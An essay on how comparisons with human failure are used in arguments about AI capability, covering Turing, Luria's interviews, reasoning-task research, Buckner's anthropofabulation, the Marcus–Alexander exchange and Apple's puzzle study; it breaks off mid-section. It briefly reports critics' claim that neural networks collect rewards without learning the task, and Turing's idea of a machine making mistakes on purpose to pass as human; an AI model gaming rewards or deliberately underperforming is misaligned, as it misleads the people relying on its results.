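# "Some humans can't do that either": comparing people and machines in arguments about AI capability

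## The four arguments and their logic

Almost every argument about what artificial intelligence (AI) can do involves comparisons with people. Typically, somebody says that a chatbot can't multiply two seven-digit numbers without writing down the steps, and somebody else answers, "Neither can most people." The first speaker counts the failure against the machine, and the second expects it not to count because most people fail too.

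People have compared humans with machines in arguments about what machines can do since the first electronic computers, though the machines are now mostly large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. These arguments take four forms. Defenders of machines use the *excusing argument* (intelligent people fail this too) and the *crediting argument* (the machine does this better than most people, so it has the ability). Sceptics use the *dismissing argument* (any child can do this and the machine can't) and the *ceiling argument* (no human can do this, so no machine will). All four use a fact about people to support a conclusion about a machine, and all four need a further premise that speakers seldom state.

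### Excusing a failure

Written out, the excusing argument goes:

1. The machine fails task X.
2. Some intelligent people fail X too.
3. Therefore the machine's failure at X does not show that it lacks intelligence.

In *Stop Judging AI Using Standards You Don't Apply to Humans*, Miessler (2025) makes the argument sarcastically, saying that AI is stupid because it can't count the b's in "blueberry", just as Einstein was stupid because he "could barely dress himself".

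The conclusion follows, provided that "show" means "prove". A sceptic who wants to prove that a machine is not intelligent because it fails X needs the rule that whatever fails X is not intelligent, and a single intelligent person who fails X disproves that rule. Psychologists have documented many such failures. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) cites the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge it more probable that two things are both true than that one of them is. Psychologists do not conclude from this that people cannot judge such probabilities.

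However, the argument gives no reason to think that the machine *is* intelligent. A brick fails X too, as some intelligent people do, and it isn't intelligent. The argument also doesn't count against the weaker claim that failing X is *evidence* of a missing ability. Even if some people who have the ability fail, failure is still evidence of lacking it whenever those who lack it fail more often than those who have it.

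Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90 per cent of people who lack some ability fail X, and that 30 per cent of those who have it also fail. Someone who starts at even odds that a candidate has the ability, and then sees the candidate fail, should lower that estimate to 25 per cent (odds of 30 to 90). It is true in this example that some able people fail too, but the failure is still informative. If 85 per cent of able people failed, the same result would lower the estimate only from 50 per cent to about 49. "Neither can most people" is therefore a much better reply than "some people can't either", but the strength of both depends on failure rates that the speakers rarely know. Even when the rates are known, they describe people, and someone still has to argue that they apply to a machine.

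Scott Alexander, a blogger, used the excusing argument in 2022 against Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of language models. The argument resembles the "name the trait" challenge in ethics, in which a vegan, for example, asks what trait justifies treating animals worse than people and then finds an animal that has it. *intelligence is jagged*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, compares disputes over AI with this challenge, but concludes that the challenge goes differently for AI because one can still name traits that people have and the leading models lack.

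### Dismissing a machine for an easy failure

A sceptic who can name such a trait has the makings of the dismissing argument:

1. Any ordinary person, even a child, can do X.
2. The machine cannot do X.
3. Therefore the machine is not intelligent.

A few years ago, it was easy to find programs that did well at hard tasks but failed at much easier ones. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, mentions programs that handled college-level mathematics but could fail to add up seven ones, and question-answering systems that beat world-class trivia players but placed Toronto in America.

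The premises establish only that the machine is not an ordinary person, which nobody had claimed. The conclusion also requires that *everything* intelligent can do X, and even a complete survey of people covers only one kind of intelligent thing. The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) remark in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that apes presumably have general intelligence despite being bad at spelling. If the ability to do X were part of what intelligence is, failing at X would show that the machine is not intelligent, however well it did at other tasks. But that claim about intelligence needs a separate argument, because the ease with which children do X does not establish it.

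More careful sceptics claim less. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) observes that LLMs make reasoning errors which people with basic training usually avoid, and infers that the models lack a check on the consistency of their own reasoning. This claim concerns only one capacity, and the paper already grants that people fall for fallacies, but adds that they can learn to recognise them. Grzankowski and colleagues reconstruct the general pattern of argument. If a model has a capability, it should perform robustly on every type of task for which that capability is enough. If it fails one of them, we should lower our confidence that it has the capability, since the capability no longer best explains its successes. This conclusion is proportionate to the evidence, and how far to lower our confidence depends on whether something else explains the failure equally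 well.

Critics often assert, without testing it, that any ordinary person can do X. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the term "anthropofabulation" for the habit of judging nonhuman performance against an inflated picture of human competence. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that 142 people had an average accuracy of 0.71 on a set of everyday causal reasoning problems, with wide variation between categories of problem. The excusing argument requires that some intelligent people fail X, while the dismissing argument requires that practically none do, so their premises cannot both be true of the same X. Testing people on X is the way to find out which premise is true.

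### Crediting a success

The crediting argument runs:

1. The machine does X as well as most people, or better.
2. In people, doing X well shows ability A.
3. Therefore the machine has ability A.

Checking the claim about "most people" requires a *human baseline*, the measured human score on the same test. Baselines can be easy to beat. Collins (2024), in *The human benchmark is typically unimpressive*, advises readers to look up how the humans did, and cites a comparison of ChatGPT's answers to medical questions with answers physicians had posted on the forum Reddit. Raters judged 78 per cent of the chatbot's answers good or very good, against 22 per cent of the physicians', but the physicians were replying to strangers on a forum, which is far from doctors' best work.

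Even with a sound human baseline, a test that indicates an ability in people may not indicate it in a machine, because the connection may depend on other facts about human beings. Chilson and Schwitzgebel use IQ tests as their example. Language models can score above the human average on them, and in people such scores may go along with a wider set of capacities, but that is a correlation within one species. Similarly, a person who multiplied as fast as a pocket calculator would be a prodigy, but the calculator's speed is not evidence that it has a prodigy's other abilities.

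The strongest recent version rests on several levels of ability rather than any single one. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that it does. Erika Johnson, who reported on the comment for their university, describes three tiers of evidence: basic literacy and adequate conversation, then olympiad gold medals and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, then revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. On this account, the leading models have reached the first two. The four scholars also use the excusing argument, saying that because people have false memories and cognitive biases, a model's tendency to present falsehoods as fact should not disqualify it. This only answers an objection, though, and their positive case rests on the tiers.

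Breadth of that kind does strengthen the case. Practice on near-identical questions might explain one high score, but it is a less plausible explanation for success in conversation, mathematics and creative work together. Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, replies that performance on tasks, even when impressive, is not sufficient evidence of general intelligence. (AGI is artificial general intelligence.) He is right that success on a list of tasks doesn't entail general intelligence. Chen and colleagues can answer that this is also true of people, whom we credit with general intelligence on this sort of evidence. The unresolved question is whether the background facts that make the inference safe for people also hold for a language model, and we can't settle that from the scores or the logic.

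### Setting a ceiling

The ceiling argument has the fewest parts:

1. No human can do X.
2. Therefore no machine can do X, or ever will.

The missing premise is that nothing can exceed human limits, and it is false. Chilson and Schwitzgebel note that people cannot calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads, which a computer can do easily. Marcus, who is skeptical of large claims about AI, acknowledges that language models have correctly solved mathematical problems that no human had solved.

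Some arguments of this form still have true conclusions. No machine will find the largest prime number, because Euclid proved that there isn't one, and human failure to find it adds no support. Long failure by many capable people suggests that a problem is hard, which is some evidence about when a machine might solve it but very little about whether one can. Defenders of machines use the same premise for the opposite purpose. Some people expect a general intelligence to know everything and solve every problem, and Chen objects that "no individual human can do that".

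### Turing on human mistakes

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped to found computer science, considered most of these arguments when computers could still do very little. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he proposed the imitation game, in which an interrogator puts typed questions to a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He then discussed a series of objections to the idea that machines could think.

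One of the objections Turing considered, the mathematical objection, starts from theorems of logic, including one of his own. A computing machine can be given a description of another machine and asked, "Will this machine ever answer 'Yes' to any question?" If the two machines are related in a certain simple way, the answer will be wrong or will never come. Objectors took this as proof that machines have a limitation the human intellect doesn't have. Turing's short answer was that nobody had shown the human intellect to be free of it. He thought the objection deserved a fuller reply, and added that "we too often give wrong answers to questions ourselves" to take much pleasure in a machine's fallibility. He also pointed out that a person who catches one machine out has beaten only that machine, and other machines might be cleverer.

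The remark about wrong answers is the excusing argument in its pure form, and Turing drew only the modest conclusion from it. His positive reasons for calling a machine intelligent came from the imitation game or from learning. He had made the same plea at more length in a 1947 lecture. A mathematician who tries out new techniques will make mistakes, and we give the mathematician another chance, but the machine "would probably be allowed no mercy". Turing therefore asked for "fair play" for machines and summed up his view by saying that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent." In a 1951 talk, printed in 1996 as *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, he went further and called the danger of mistakes "an unavoidable corollary" of a mathematician's power to find entirely new methods. Some errors do arise that way, but not all of them, and Turing's 1950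 paper imagines a machine that does nothing but type out "0 = 1".

He was equally reluctant to credit a machine for beating people. In the 1947 lecture he guessed that it would be quite easy to program a computer to beat an average chess player, but said he would not consider the win very significant. He wanted a machine that could learn from experience.

The section "Arguments from Various Disabilities" in the 1950 paper collects claims that a machine will never, for example, have a sense of humour, fall in love, enjoy strawberries and cream or do something really new. "No support is usually offered for these statements," Turing wrote. He suspected that they came from experience of existing machines, which were ugly and good for one narrow purpose. He compared people who generalised from those machines to English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that learning French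 is silly. The ceiling argument is a similar generalisation, but from people instead of old machines.

### Performance and competence

The gaps in the crediting and dismissing arguments have a common source, which a distinction from linguistics helps describe. Chomsky (1965) separated *competence*, "the speaker-hearer's knowledge of his language", from *performance*, the actual use of language in concrete situations. A native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" (Firestone's example) knows the correct form and has made an error of performance, whereas an English speaker who understands no Mandarin lacks competence in that language.

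Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, restate the distinction without presupposing a human kind of knowledge. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour meets a standard of success on a task. Competence is the system's capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student who cheats performs well without the competence, while a student who knows the material but freezes with anxiety performs badly despite having it. Anxiety here is an *auxiliary factor*, something outside the ability under test that lowers performance. The crediting argument goes wrong when the machine is like the student who cheats, and the dismissing argument goes wrong when it is like the anxious student.

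Researchers can often remove an auxiliary factor and test again, which keeps it from becoming an excuse for any failure. Firestone describes one case in which this revealed the ability and one in which the failure remained. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing of gravity, but they also have poor control of their hands. So psychologists showed them puppet shows in which objects either rested on a surface or floated unsupported, and the babies stared longer at the floating ones, showing that they did know something about gravity. Chimpanzees raised near English speakers do not learn to speak, perhaps because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers tried to teach American Sign Language to a chimpanzee they named Nim Chimpsky. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never acquired the syntax, even though he no longer needed to speak.

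The distinction also gives the excusing argument two readings. "Intelligent people fail X" may mean that they have the ability but slipped, which suggests that the machine may have slipped too. Or it may mean that they lack the ability but are intelligent in other ways, like someone who speaks no Mandarin. In that case the machine may lack the ability too, and the excuse is a defense only of the claim that it is intelligent in general. People who say "neither can most people" rarely specify which they mean.

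### Human-level, human-like, and what follows

A machine is *human-level* on a test if it scores as high as people do, and *human-like* if it succeeds, fails and hesitates in the same pattern as they do. Turing's list of machines' supposed disabilities included the inability to make mistakes, which would let an interrogator unmask a machine by its "deadly accuracy" in arithmetic. Such a machine would be far above human level but not human-like, and Turing expected one built for the imitation game to make mistakes on purpose. He also allowed that a machine might think very differently from a person. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* finds evidence of human-likeness in errors. It gave 46 language models the same causal reasoning test as the 142 people, and the models tended to have trouble with the same categories of problem as people did.

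Firestone separates the question of whether a machine is humanlike from the question of whether it is truly intelligent, and from the engineering goal of building an intelligent machine. People arguing about AI often shift between conclusions like these, which need different evidence. The claim that a system is intelligent is about its range. Chilson and Schwitzgebel define general intelligence as the ability to use information to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments, so passing or failing a single task can't settle whether a system has it. The claim that a system can reason is narrower, and the way to test it is to vary the problem and see whether the system still succeeds. Whether a system is useful depends on how often it makes errors at the task, how much harm the errors do and what the alternative is. A calculator is useful even though it doesn't reason. An intelligent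 witness with false memories is still a bad witness, and telling a user whose chatbot has invented a source that people misremember things too doesn't help.

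## The case that human failure exposes a double standard

People who answer a machine's failure with "most people can't do that either" are often making an accusation as well as an excuse. We see people fail a task and go on believing that they have the ability behind it, but when a machine fails the same task, we conclude that it lacks the ability. Put as strongly as possible, the excusing argument is about consistency:

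1. Critics infer from the machine's failure at X that it lacks ability A.
2. Many people fail X in a similar way, and the critics don't infer that those people lack A.
3. Nothing else we know about the people and the machine justifies the difference.
4. Therefore the critics should either drop the inference about the machine or accept it about the people.

This version doesn't depend on one exceptional person, and it holds even though failure is still evidence. If failing X counts only a little against people, it should count no more against the machine unless someone can explain why. A critic can dispute the second or third premise. Defenders of machines have focused mostly on the second, which is a factual claim about how well people do.

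### Alexander's reply to Marcus

Scott Alexander set out an unusually full version of this argument on his blog Astral Codex Ten in 2022, when the debate was about GPT-3, an OpenAI model now several generations old. Gary Marcus had been collecting questions about everyday situations that GPT-2 and GPT-3 got wrong, and he argued that the systems had no cognitive models of the world. In Alexander's reconstruction, Marcus reasoned that GPT made ridiculous mistakes no human would make, and that anyone able to model the world would avoid them. On this reasoning, even a GPT with enough data to answer every question would be little more than a giant lookup table.

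Alexander disputed the claim that no human would make such mistakes. He put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who got 73 per cent right, compared with 63 per cent for GPT-3. "Did this 5 year old have world-modeling ability, or not?" he asked. Five-year-olds reason worse than adults, he observed, but they aren't missing a lobe of the brain.

One child's answers to one list of questions are anecdotal, and a ten-point gap between two such scores means little. The question is still awkward for Marcus, because "no" sounds absurd and "yes" means that someone can have the ability and get more than a quarter of the questions wrong. His best answer is probably "yes", based on evidence other than the quiz. We have plenty of other evidence that a five-year-old models the world, since she can find her shoes and guess what her brother will do if she takes his toy. In 2022 we had much less evidence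 of that kind about GPT-3.

Alexander also wanted to put the questions to people who were asleep, since researchers have managed to question dreamers, and he predicted that they would do badly too. He had no results and offered only a dream of his own, in which his bride failed to turn up and he married a friend so as not to disappoint the guests, which made total sense to him at the time. We know sleep was the trouble because he reasons well when awake. To excuse GPT-3 in the same way, someone would have to find conditions in which it answered the questions correctly.

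For adults who are awake, he relied on Sarah Constantin's *Humans Who Are Not Concentrating Are Not General Intelligences* (2019), a blog post about GPT-2. Constantin found that the model's sample texts looked normal when she skimmed them but didn't make sense when she read them carefully. In a mock science report, a scientist names some unicorns after their distinctive horn, and the next sentence gives them four horns each. In a Tolkien pastiche, the morning mist clears and the day turns to dusk. A few of her acquaintances couldn't find anything wrong even when they looked for flaws. She concluded that GPT-2 could pass the Turing test "against humans on autopilot".

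Alexander cited Constantin's post for the claim that most adults, unless they concentrate, make mistakes like GPT's or gloss over them. Her examples are much better evidence that people gloss over such mistakes than that they make them, because it is easier to overlook an absurdity in someone else's text than to write one. Her title also implies that people who *do* concentrate are general intelligences, and she thought explicit reasoning was generally beyond machine learning at the time. Language models have since won olympiad gold medals, so that limit no longer holds, but in 2022 a critic could have quoted her post against Alexander.

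Alexander's weakest evidence was an anonymous post from the message board 4chan. The poster claimed to have done IQ research and found that most people with low scores can't handle hypothetical questions, such as how they would have felt yesterday evening if they hadn't eaten breakfast or lunch. Alexander said he had no proof that the poster was genuine, though the post matched some of his own experience giving cognitive exams. The post deserves no weight because it names no study and nobody can check its claims.

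Alexander used this evidence, along with some Soviet interviews and a famous puzzle about a bank teller, to suggest that people assemble reasoning out of weaker abilities. On this view, the brain begins by predicting patterns and adds layers of abstraction to predict them better, and some of those layers come to look like logic. He thought GPT-3 might be a small version of the same thing. GPT-2 had about a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and GPT-3 about a hundred billion, while the estimate he called "irresponsible" is a hundred trillion for the human brain. He was close to 50-50 on whether this view was right, and objected that Marcus treated it as already refuted.

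Marcus offered to bet that he could find many failures in GPT-4 within a day. Alexander declined because he also expected Marcus to find them, and made five predictions of his own.

| Prediction | Alexander's confidence | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2030, someone releases a deep-learning language model that Marcus admits is significantly better than those of 2022 | 97% | Correct |
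| Before 2030, such a model makes few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning, and can perhaps beat a ten-year-old at it | 66% | Probably correct about the ten-year-old; "few or no" is still arguable |
| The first system that most people agree is AGI descends from the kind of deep learning behind GPT-3 | 90% | Open, though the leading candidates do |
| That system involves no paradigm shift centred on hand-built "neurosymbolic" parts, which combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules | 66% | Open |
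| That system involves no further paradigm shift at all, beyond what it needs to handle more than short texts | 40% | Open |

Marcus accepts that language models have solved mathematical problems no human had solved, which is enough to judge the 97 per cent prediction. The verdict on the prediction about the ten-year-old is inferred from much harder tests. The three predictions about AGI can't be settled until most people agree that some system qualifies. Even then, judges may disagree about whether training models to reason at length, or letting them run code, counts as a paradigm shift.

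Alexander's forecasts of how far GPT-3's approach could go have held up well. But that doesn't show that GPT-3 and the five-year-old failed for similar reasons in 2022, because later models may have overcome a deficit the child never had.

### Luria's peasants

Alexander's most striking evidence came from interviews that the psychologist A. R. Luria conducted in the Soviet Union in the early 1930s. Luria told an Uzbek peasant that all bears are white where there is always snow and that Novaya Zemlya always has snow, then asked what colour the bears there were. The peasant said he had seen only black bears and did not talk about what he had not seen. In another exchange, Luria said that Germany has no camels and that the city of B is in Germany. The peasant supposed that B should have camels if it was a large city. Alexander inferred that people don't start out able to solve even obvious logical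 problems, but become good at them by absorbing a culture's tradition of abstract thought.

*Culture and Thought* (Cole and Scribner, 1974), a review of psychological research across cultures, describes a part of Luria's work that Alexander left out. Luria also told peasants that cotton grows where it is hot and humid and that a certain village is hot and humid, and they had no difficulty concluding that cotton grows there. The problem has the same form as the one about the bears, which nearly all the unschooled peasants outside the collective farms refused. Villagers with a little schooling, or with experience of planning collective farm work, accepted the bear problem and solved it. The peasants already knew about cotton and said so, so their answers don't settle the matter, but they make it less likely that the logical form kept them from solving the bear problem.

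Cole, Scribner and their colleagues found the same habits among the Kpelle people of Liberia. In one problem, the town chief gets vexed if Flumo or Yakpalo drinks cane juice, and Yakpalo is drinking it. A village elder said the chief was not vexed. He explained that Flumo makes trouble when he drinks but Yakpalo goes to lie down, and people don't get vexed with a man who gives them no trouble. His answer is wrong given the problem's premises, but Cole and Scribner show that it follows validly from the ones he substituted. On problems of this kind, traditional adults answered correctly 33 per cent of the time, mostly for the wrong reason, while Kpelle high-school students did so 90 per cent of the time.

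Another experiment shows how misleading a low score can be. The researchers used a metal box with three panels. Pressing a button in one panel produced a marble, and putting the marble into another produced candy. Only 8 per cent of unschooled Kpelle adults combined the two steps without prompting, about the same rate as American kindergarten children. Many participants seemed frightened of the box, and many spent a long time playing with its screws. When the researchers rebuilt the problem with matchboxes, keys and a locked box, 70 to 80 per cent solved it.

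They then worried that people could guess half the answer because everyone knows what keys are for, so they mixed parts of the two set-ups. People did well when they took the keys from matchboxes and dropped them into the strange box, and badly when they had to get the keys out of the strange box first. Cole and Scribner concluded that people struggled with knowing how to begin, not with linking the steps.

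Cole and Scribner lean towards the view that Luria's subjects declined to reason from premises they had no reason to believe, rather than being unable to. They describe "a refusal to remain within the boundaries of the problem", and say they have no evidence for a "primitive" logic. In one study, the Kpelle gave no more wrong answers than American college students to a folk-tale problem about two suitors. They gave fewer right ones because a fifth of their answers were irrelevant, such as that they would rather die than accept either man. Scribner (1976), in *Situating the experiment in cross cultural research*, adds that anthropologists have recorded elegant chains of inference in how people in such societies settle disputes.

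Refusal can't explain every failure, though. When Scribner asked people to repeat a problem, they often dropped a premise or turned the question into a statement, even right after hearing it again. Someone who has lost a premise isn't refusing to use it. Some developmental psychologists still take Luria's interviews at face value, as evidence of a lack of understanding.

The best evidence against that view comes from *Reasoning From Unfamiliar Premises*, a study of illiterate adults with no schooling and adults with a little schooling. The researchers gave them problems with premises that were unfamiliar or contradicted everyday experience. With a minimal prompt, both groups relied on experience, as Luria's peasants had. When the researchers told them to think of the premises as describing a distant planet, both groups reasoned accurately and justified their answers from the premises. That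 instruction could not have taught them logic, so they must have had the ability already.

*Does The Hedgehog Climb Trees?* (1998) treats "empirical" and "theoretical" reasoning as two patterns of human reasoning, and illustrates them with a problem from Scribner. Everyone who owns a house pays house tax, and Boima doesn't pay house tax. Does he own a house? A schooled person will probably say no, but someone drawing on experience with taxes might wonder whether Boima owns a house and is behind on his payments.

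Given these findings, Luria's interviews are poor evidence that normal adults can't reason from premises, so no one can cite them to excuse a machine that really lacks that ability. They are strong evidence, however, that a trained observer can watch someone fail an easy problem and misjudge what that person can do. Cole and Scribner complain that psychologists too readily conclude from a poor score that a person lacks whatever process they think the test measures. The strange metal box is a good example of what Millière and Rathkopf call an auxiliary factor. Anyone who blames a failure on such a factor needs a second test to support that explanation, whether the failure is a person's or a language model's.

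### When educated people fail

University students fail simple-looking tests of reasoning too. *Reason and Rationality* (Samuels, Stich and Faucher, 1999) describes a typical version of the selection task, which Peter Wason introduced in 1966. Participants see cards on a table, including an E, a 5 and a 4, and must say which to turn over to test the claim that a card with a vowel on one side has an odd number on the other. The right answer is the E and the 4, because only a vowel paired with an even number would falsify the claim. Most people choose the E, but many also choose the 5, which can't falsify the claim whatever is on its back, and most leave out the 4. With abstract material like this, usually no more than about one person in ten picks exactly the right cards.

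Far more people succeed on some other versions of the selection task, and psychologists disagree about why. *A summary of 16 theories of the selection task* includes the theory that people choose whichever cards seem relevant, given how they understood the instructions. Chater and Oaksford warn that it can be hard to say which theory determines the "right" answer to a reasoning task.

The bank-teller puzzle that Alexander mentioned is Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's Linda problem. Participants read that Linda is 31, single, outspoken and bright, and that she cared deeply about discrimination as a philosophy student. Eighty-nine per cent of those with no background in statistics thought she was more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. That can't be right, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Eighty-five per cent of graduate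 students in decision science at Stanford's business school made the same mistake.

Medical training doesn't prevent these mistakes either. In 1978 researchers asked staff and students at Harvard Medical School how likely it is that someone who tests positive for a disease has it, if the disease affects one person in a thousand and the test has a false positive rate of 5 per cent. Among a thousand people, there will be about one true positive and fifty false ones, so the answer is about 2 per cent. Only 18 per cent came close, and 45 per cent said 95 per cent.

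Samuels and colleagues use the term "pessimistic interpretation" for the view that such results show ordinary people lack the competence for many reasoning tasks and rely on rough shortcuts instead. The Oxford philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen argued in *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?* (1981, reprinted 2008) that no experiment could show this. He began by pointing out that the students who fail these tests go on to run "the sophisticated institutions of modern civilisation", and that people could hardly drive cars if they were hopeless at judging uncertainty.

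His main argument was that the standards of good reasoning can come only from our own considered judgements about which inferences are acceptable. Logicians tidy these judgements into a consistent system, much as a grammarian works from native speakers' judgements about sentences. A psychologist describing people's underlying competence has to start from the same judgements, so the account of how people are able to reason must agree with the account of how they should. When people give wrong answers, Cohen thought, they have slipped, or they lack some specialised education, or the experimenter has applied the wrong standard. For example, someone who hears "bank teller" as "bank teller who isn't a feminist" makes no error in ranking it as less likely than "feminist bank teller".

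Cohen's paper drew a long series of replies. Stephen Stich, a philosopher who sided with the psychologists, objected in "Right you are, if you think you are" that people's considered judgements can endorse bad rules. Many gamblers believe even on reflection that a run of reds makes black more likely, but their conviction doesn't make the rule a good one. Kahneman complained that Cohen had left room for only two kinds of error, excusable ones by the subjects and inexcusable ones by the psychologists. The journal was still printing responses two years later, including Adler (1983), *The rationality of the (lay) scientist: Toward reconciliation*.

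Neither side's position fully supports the defenders of machines. If Cohen was right, people are guaranteed to be competent because the standard comes from their own judgements. A language model has no such guarantee, so we have a principled reason to treat its failures differently. If his critics were right, widespread failure can reveal a real defect in competence, in machines as well as in people. Kahneman's complaint applies to AI too, since a defender who blames every wrong answer on the prompt or the test lets no result count against the model.

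The precedent does support a narrower charge of a double standard, against critics who take a machine's failure at such a task as proof that it can't reason at all. Psychologists have never applied that rule to their students. People who fail the selection task can still reason about many things, and neither side of the dispute denied it.

### An inflated picture of human ability

*Morgan's Canon, Meet Hume's Dictum* (Cameron Buckner, 2013) uses research on animals to explain why careful people would use one rule for machines and another for themselves. Psychologists have long guarded against anthropomorphism, the habit of crediting animals with human traits on thin evidence. Buckner calls the opposite error *anthropofabulation*. People make it when they set the standard for a vague psychological term at the human level and also exaggerate what humans typically do.

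His main example is the dispute over whether chimpanzees have a "theory of mind", the ability to represent what others see, want or believe. Chimpanzees take account of what a rival can see when they compete with it, but have mostly failed to do so in cooperative tasks. Sceptics such as Daniel Povinelli say that a real theory of mind requires explicit reasoning about mental states across very different situations. But Povinelli concedes that people don't rely on this ability in most of their everyday dealings with each other, so most human social behaviour wouldn't meet that standard either.

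Buckner marks typical human performance with one plus sign and the highest ranges with two. He allows that someone might have good reasons to define a term by typical performance, but he objects to the assumption that only the two-plus level is "genuine". To correct it, he recommends David Hume's rule that a mental operation shared by people and animals should be explained the same way in both. Hume complained that philosophers' theories of the mind required a subtlety beyond even "children and the common people in our own species".

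In *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, Buckner (2021) applies the diagnosis to criticisms of deep learning, including some by Marcus. Critics said that neural networks need too much data, that tiny changes to an image can fool them, that nobody can interpret their decisions, and that they find ways to collect rewards without learning the task. Buckner replies that human decisions are opaque too, that people are notorious for gaming rewards, and that human learning involves many more examples than people commonly assume.

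Anyone who has worked under a sales target will accept the reply about gaming rewards. The reply about data is weaker. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, played over 100 million games against itself, and Lee can't have played more than 50,000 in his life. Unnoticed human practice would have to account for a difference of at least a factor of two thousand.

Psychologists use the distinction between competence and performance to argue that people who make mistakes may still have the underlying ability, but linguists have used the same distinction to dismiss language models, arguing that the models merely capture patterns of usage. Millière (2024) thinks this dismissal may be premature, and in *Language Models as Models of Language* he reviews evidence that the models can learn the hierarchical structure of sentences.

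Buckner says that biased reasoning sometimes reaches the right answer, and that he isn't trying to establish that neural networks are intelligent. His 2021 article also leaves language aside, though he expects the same biases there. The charge of anthropofabulation doesn't apply to a critic who has measured human performance and found it better than the machine's. It is also possible to overrate machines, which is why *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (2025) calls for experiments that neither overstate nor underplay what AI systems can do.

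### The 2026 version

In a February 2026 *Nature* comment, Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks argued that machines should be judged by the same standard as people. Chen's summary, quoted in Johnson's report, was that "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too". According to *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, they observe that we never look inside other people's heads to check for understanding. We infer it from behaviour, conversation and problem-solving, and they want the same method used for machines.

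They answer most objections by pointing to an intelligent person with the same supposed defect. Language models have no body, but Stephen Hawking interacted with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. Models learn slowly, but a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a year. They answer the objection that models "hallucinate", or invent facts, by noting that people have false memories and biases too, and they add that hallucination is becoming less common.

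Several readers of Daily Nous objected. Elisa Freschi argued that the word "hallucination" covers two different things, because a model has picked the wrong statistical correlate and can make kinds of mistakes that people don't. Another reader said that a philosophy professor can tell you roughly where their knowledge ends, whereas a model's errors are unpredictable. Both readers accept that people get things wrong, but deny that they do so in the way models do. The reply about false memories refutes the claim that nothing generally intelligent could hallucinate, but it doesn't show that the two kinds of error are alike or equally common.

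The philosopher Tim Maudlin attacked the third premise, that nothing else we know justifies the difference. He said that a large enough lookup table could, in principle, produce all the right answers without any intelligence. He argued that we credit other people with intelligence partly because we know they are people, with brains like ours, and that ignoring this would be bad reasoning. He compared judging intelligence to shopping for fruit. A glance is normally enough to tell that fruit is real, but not if you know that many people have spent a long time making convincing imitations.

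Maudlin is right that unequal treatment isn't always bias, but his point weakens the positive case for machine intelligence more than it weakens the complaint about double standards. What we know about people's brains may be a reason to forgive their failures more readily than a machine's. It doesn't support the claim that humans *never* make such mistakes, since 85 per cent of the decision-science students tested made one.

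A critic who gives up that claim can still be consistent by thinking less of people. Constantin did so in her title, and a sceptic could agree with her that inattentive people aren't really reasoning, and say the same of GPT-3. If we treat people and machines equally, we can't conclude that a machine lacks an ability from evidence we wouldn't accept against a person, but equal treatment doesn't establish whether either of them has the ability.

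A similar score also doesn't put the machine at the level of the person who got it. Saying that GPT-3 had reached the level of a slightly slow five-year-old assumes what Chilson and Schwitzgebel call the linear model of intelligence, on which we can rank all intelligent beings, at least roughly, on a single scale from less to more intelligent. But GPT-3 could write a passable essay, which the five-year-old presumably couldn't, and she could do many things in a kitchen or a playground that GPT-3 couldn't. The scores of 63 and 73 per cent don't measure any of these abilities.

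## The case that human failure does not excuse machines

Critics of AI can grant that people fail a task and still hold the same failure against a machine. They have three reasons, which they often conflate. First, we build machines to do what people do badly, so a machine that shares our weaknesses has achieved little. Second, people fail because they run out of memory or attention, while the machine may lack the mechanism the task requires. Third, we know a lot about how a person came to give an answer, so the same behaviour can justify different conclusions about a person and a machine.

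### Marcus on arithmetic errors

Marcus replied to Alexander's essay in *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?* (2022) and put the argument about standards in a footnote. He distinguished AGI that copies people exactly, mistakes included, from AGI that does better than people where they are particularly flawed. Humans are lousy at arithmetic, he wrote, but nobody should be able to claim AGI by building a machine that makes arithmetic errors. He thought Alexander's long passage about Luria's peasants worked only against the idea of copying people, which he didn't hold.

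Marcus also objected to Alexander's word "prove". He said he had only ever treated GPT's failures as *evidence* that researchers should consider alternatives to making the same models bigger. The excusing argument doesn't refute that weaker claim. Marcus accepted Alexander's two bets about paradigm shifts, and put the chance that AGI needs such a shift at 90 per cent.

### Apple's puzzles

Three years later the same dispute arose over failures that had been tested much more carefully. In June 2025, *The Illusion of Thinking*, by six researchers at Apple (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), reported tests of "reasoning models", which write out a long chain of working before they answer. The researchers distrusted the usual mathematics benchmarks because the questions might have been in the models' training data, and because nobody can raise the difficulty of such questions in controlled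 steps. So they used four puzzles that can be made any size.

| Puzzle | Task | Shortest solution |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of discs to another of three pegs, one disc at a time, never putting a larger disc on a smaller one | 31 moves for five discs, 255 for eight, 1,023 for ten |
| Checker Jumping | Make red and blue checkers swap ends of a row that has one empty space, by sliding or jumping forwards | 24 moves for four of each colour |
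| River Crossing | Ferry actors and their agents over a river in a small boat, never leaving an actor with a rival agent unless the actor's own agent is there | 11 trips for three pairs |
| Blocks World | Rearrange stacked blocks into a set order, moving only the top block of a stack | Grows roughly in line with the number of blocks |

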